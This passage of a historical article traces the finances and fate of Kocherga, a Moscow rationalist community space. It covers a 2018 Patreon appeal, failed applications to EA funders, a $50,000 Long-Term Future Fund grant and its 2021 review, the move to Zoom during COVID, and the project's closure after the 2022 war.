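He tried again in August 2018, with two or three months of cash left, asking for monthly pledges through Patreon. This time he wrote in English for LessWrong readers, most of whom lived too far away to visit. He argued that a donation would go further in Moscow than in the Bay Area or New York, because rent, salaries and taxes were lower, and that Kocherga lacked money but not talented people. He also thought Kocherga probably benefited rationalists in the US, since some Russians it reached would work on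 AI safety or move to the US, though he admitted that this was hard to measure.

He estimated that $1,000 a month would significantly improve Kocherga's chances of survival. With $2,000, he could be confident of staying open unless the landlord ended the lease or sold the premises to someone who did. He could also hire another full-time employee, or hire a part-time one and spend the rest on renovations. With $3,000 or more, he would start looking for a new venue within a few months or consider a mortgage on the existing one.

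He called these figures crude, and they did not include Patreon's fees or a 6% Russian tax. They also look optimistic, because Kocherga was losing $1,000 to $3,000 a month, and $2,000 could have covered both the loss and a new salary only if the loss stayed near the bottom of that range.

Readers were enthusiastic, but their pledges were small. Three named amounts of $20, $30 and $50, and a few others promised unspecified sums. If all three meant monthly payments, they came to a tenth of Matyukhin's lowest target. He didn't publish what the Patreon page brought in. Six months later he was still asking for supporters, so the page probably never came close to $2,000.

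### The Harry Potter readers

Matyukhin hoped that *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMoR) would bring many new visitors in September 2018. In this novel by Yudkowsky, the characters form hypotheses about their magical world and test them. It was popular in Russia, and by August a crowdfunding campaign had raised $70,000 to print the Russian translation. Kocherga served as the main collection point in Moscow, but the money was for printing and was not income for Kocherga.

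The novel, HPMoR, had already brought many people into the community elsewhere. Habryka (2019) wrote in *Long-Term Future Fund* that a substantial number of the community's "top people" had joined after reading the book and feeling a deep connection to it.

Kocherga handed out about 5,000 copies of the novel to 3,000 people, according to *Kocherga's leaflet*. Most of them knew the novel but little about LessWrong or effective altruism (EA), so Matyukhin designed a folded leaflet about Kocherga, rationality and EA and gave one out with each set of books. The capital letters in its list of activities spelled "cthulhu fhtagn", a phrase from H. P. Lovecraft, in Russian. Matyukhin reported that people liked the leaflet, and he offered the design file to groups in other cities.

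Three thousand people had to come to Kocherga to collect their books, a large audience for a place with about 1,000 visits a month. If one in thirteen had come back once a month, their visits would have covered a monthly loss of $1,000. Matyukhin didn't publish how many came back. The finances were still bad in February 2019, so either few became regulars or the effect was slow.

### Refusals from EA funders

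Several readers of the 2018 appeal suggested that Matyukhin apply for EA grants. He wondered whether there would be legal problems, because Kocherga was not a non-profit and he had heard that non-profits in Russia could be "politically complicated". Oliver Habryka, who worked on LessWrong and later wrote the Long-Term Future Fund's case for Kocherga, replied that most grant recipients were private individuals.

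A more serious difficulty was that Kocherga had not done very well at effective altruism (EA). Members held a few EA meetups in 2016 and formed a team of five or six, who translated parts of an EA handbook but couldn't agree on what to do next. Some thought AI safety was the only cause that mattered and wanted to study mathematics or eventually work abroad, while others preferred local causes. "Earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate, had little appeal because Russian incomes were much lower than American ones. The team became inactive, and by August 2018 several attempts to restart it had failed. Matyukhin thought EA in Russia needed money less than it needed an enthusiastic manager with about ten hours a week to spare.

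In December 2018 he applied to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) for a community-building grant. CEA warned him that the bar would be higher because he was applying outside the normal round, then turned him down and asked him to reapply. The next round, in February 2019, had a budget of only $150,000, and he did not apply because Kocherga might have had to compete with EA Russia, a separate team.

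He also tried the EA Meta Fund, which supported projects that strengthen the EA movement itself and seemed to him the closest match. The fund wasn't interested and told him to apply for the CEA grant instead. He considered writing long posts to improve Kocherga's reputation among English-speaking readers, but they would have taken a lot of work and he doubted they would help.

He explained all this in the comments under the leaflet post in February 2019, after a member of the Long-Term Future Fund urged him to apply there. He had assumed that the fund, which concentrates on humanity's long-term prospects, wasn't relevant to Kocherga. An unexpected donation of about $715,000 had led the fund to reopen applications for two weeks, and he may have applied during the extension.

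### The $50,000 grant

The Long-Term Future Fund gave Matyukhin $50,000, one of 21 grants worth $875,150 in total. It lists the payout date as 21 March 2019, but the money probably arrived later, because in late April Habryka still described all the grants as recommendations that CEA had to check. CEA did not approve two of them, including one to give copies of HPMoR to mathematics olympiad competitors.

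In his application, Matyukhin argued that there was a gap between EA groups that met once a month and the much more productive large communities. Closing it, he wrote, required organisation and software that small groups didn't have. Kocherga would build these and become a model for EA communities elsewhere. Besides covering current expenses, he planned to:

- hire two more people;
- start new kinds of events and help members form working groups;
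- build a website where members could announce private meetups or find partners for coaching;
- run more and better rationality workshops.

Growth carried a risk that he raised himself, that Kocherga might attract many people who called themselves effective altruists without sharing the movement's values.

Matyukhin did not publish a budget for the grant, but his 2018 figures allow a rough estimate of how long it could last. In 2018 he thought that raising donations from $1,000 to $2,000 a month would pay for another full-time employee, which suggests that an employee cost at most $1,000 a month. Two such employees and a monthly loss of $1,000 to $3,000 would have used $3,000 to $5,000 a month. At that rate the $50,000 grant would have lasted 10 to 17 months, until between early and late 2020.

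Habryka's main reason for the grant was the size of the Russian community, which surprised him and which he took as a sign of competent organisers. They had translated the Sequences and HPMoR, and distributed more than 7,000 printed copies of the novel. He concluded from Matyukhin's 2018 post that they were good at running a space and events without losing their culture, and that they cared about careful thinking. He also hoped the grant would help talented Russians and their ideas reach the English-speaking groups where he expected most intellectual progress to happen. He thought a Russian community might also find opportunities in AI policy that outsiders couldn't, though he found that harder to judge.

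Habryka described Kocherga as "financially self-sustaining", but the accounts in the same 2018 post contradict this. A venue that covered its costs could have spent the whole $50,000 grant on growth. If Kocherga was still losing money at its 2018 rate, a year of losses would have used up $12,000 to $36,000 of the grant.

Habryka worried instead that by moving closer to EA, Kocherga would pay less attention to its members' judgement, as he thought had happened to some local and student groups. He didn't know of any major insights or unusually talented people from the Moscow community, although he put much of this down to the language barrier. The fund paid out $50,000, about as much as the lowest estimate of Matyukhin's whole Yandex bonus, but Habryka wanted to talk to the organisers and learn more about the Russian groups before making more grants of this kind.

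### The 2021 review

Nuño Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, reviewed the outcomes of the fund's grants from two rounds, including Kocherga's. Ozzie Gooen, another recipient in the April 2019 round, suggested the review. Sempere briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each recipient, aiming to get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fifth of the time. He judged each grant by whether it had achieved its stated purpose or something similarly valuable.

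Of the 23 grants he rated, 6 were more successful than expected, 5 were as successful as expected, and 6 fell short to some degree. He found too little information on the other 6. He left out 5 additional grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

Sempere rated Kocherga's grant "as successful as expected" in one of only two evaluations he published in full. Matyukhin, whom he had contacted, told him in some detail that the grant kept Kocherga going until 2020, after which it became financially independent and continued online. Matyukhin also said he had felt somewhat burnt out but had become more optimistic about Kocherga's value to EA. Sempere thought the case for its impact was much the same as three years earlier.

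The verdict depends almost entirely on evidence from Matyukhin. Sempere found Kocherga difficult to evaluate as a non-Russian, and the other evidence he listed was Matyukhin's 2018 post, his LessWrong profile and a website in Russian. The published evaluation doesn't mention whether Kocherga hired the two people, built the website or improved its workshops. It supports the modest conclusion that the grant helped Kocherga survive for about another year. Survival was part of the plan, but the fund had also hoped for growth and closer links with groups abroad.

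### From the rooms to Zoom

Kocherga's rooms closed during the COVID-19 pandemic, probably in the spring of 2020. Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, shut all non-essential businesses from 30 March, and many owners feared that their businesses would not recover (Galaydov, 2020, *Moscow’s Small Businesses Feel the Pinch Under Coronavirus Lockdown*). In the reply that Sempere quoted in June 2021, Matyukhin wrote that Kocherga had moved everything to Zoom "a year ago", which is consistent with a closure that spring.

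Neither founder has said which month the rooms closed, or whether they first closed them temporarily and gave up the lease later. They had good reason not to wait long, because at the 2018 rent each month without visitors would have cost $3,500 before any other expense, more than the worst monthly loss Matyukhin had reported when the rooms were open.

Kocherga held 8 to 12 events a week online and had about 100 to 120 registrations. In 2018 it had held 9 to 12 a week in the rooms, where the fund estimated attendance at about 100. The events programme therefore seems to have stayed nearly the same size after the move, although some people who register for a free Zoom event never turn up. Kocherga lost everyone who had used the rooms outside the events.

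The claim of financial independence is more believable for an online Kocherga than for the anti-café. By the 2018 accounts, visitors paid $5,000 to $5,500 a month for time in the rooms, which cost $5,100 a month in rent, cleaning, supplies and repairs, plus the receptionists' wages. Closing the rooms would therefore have saved at least as much as it lost. Matyukhin mentioned some paid online training, and that income might have covered the low costs that remained, though he gave no figures for it.

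The reading club kept notes of some meetings in this period. Kocherga's *Эссе с LessWrong* ("Essays from LessWrong") has entries for two meetings in August 2020, beginning with an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander against lying and abuse in the service of a good cause. In December 2021 members discussed essays by Nate Soares on guilt and on caring about other people. The last entry is for a lecture on 28 February 2022 about the book version of the Sequences, which covered common biases, the creation of friendly AI, and the naivety of expecting an AI to arrive and put everything in order.

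### The war and the end

Russia had begun its full-scale invasion of Ukraine four days before that lecture. Matyukhin left the country after the war started. In a LessWrong comment, he wrote that the project had been "mostly dead" since then, and that "we" had shut down all the remaining chats and archived the website a few months before the comment. He did not name the chats, but the largest may have been the Russian LessWrong community's Slack, which had more than 1,500 registered members in 2018, about 150 of them active each week.

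The comment probably dates from late 2024 or early 2025. Matyukhin was replying to someone who had asked under his 2018 appeal whether Kocherga was still active and noted that the last comment there was six years old. Most of the earlier discussion came in the weeks after the appeal. Kocherga's chats and website had therefore outlasted most of its activities by around two years.

Matyukhin wrote that he sometimes thought it would be nice to publish a post-mortem but wasn't sure it would ever happen. In February 2026 that comment was still the newest on his LessWrong profile, and no post-mortem had appeared there.
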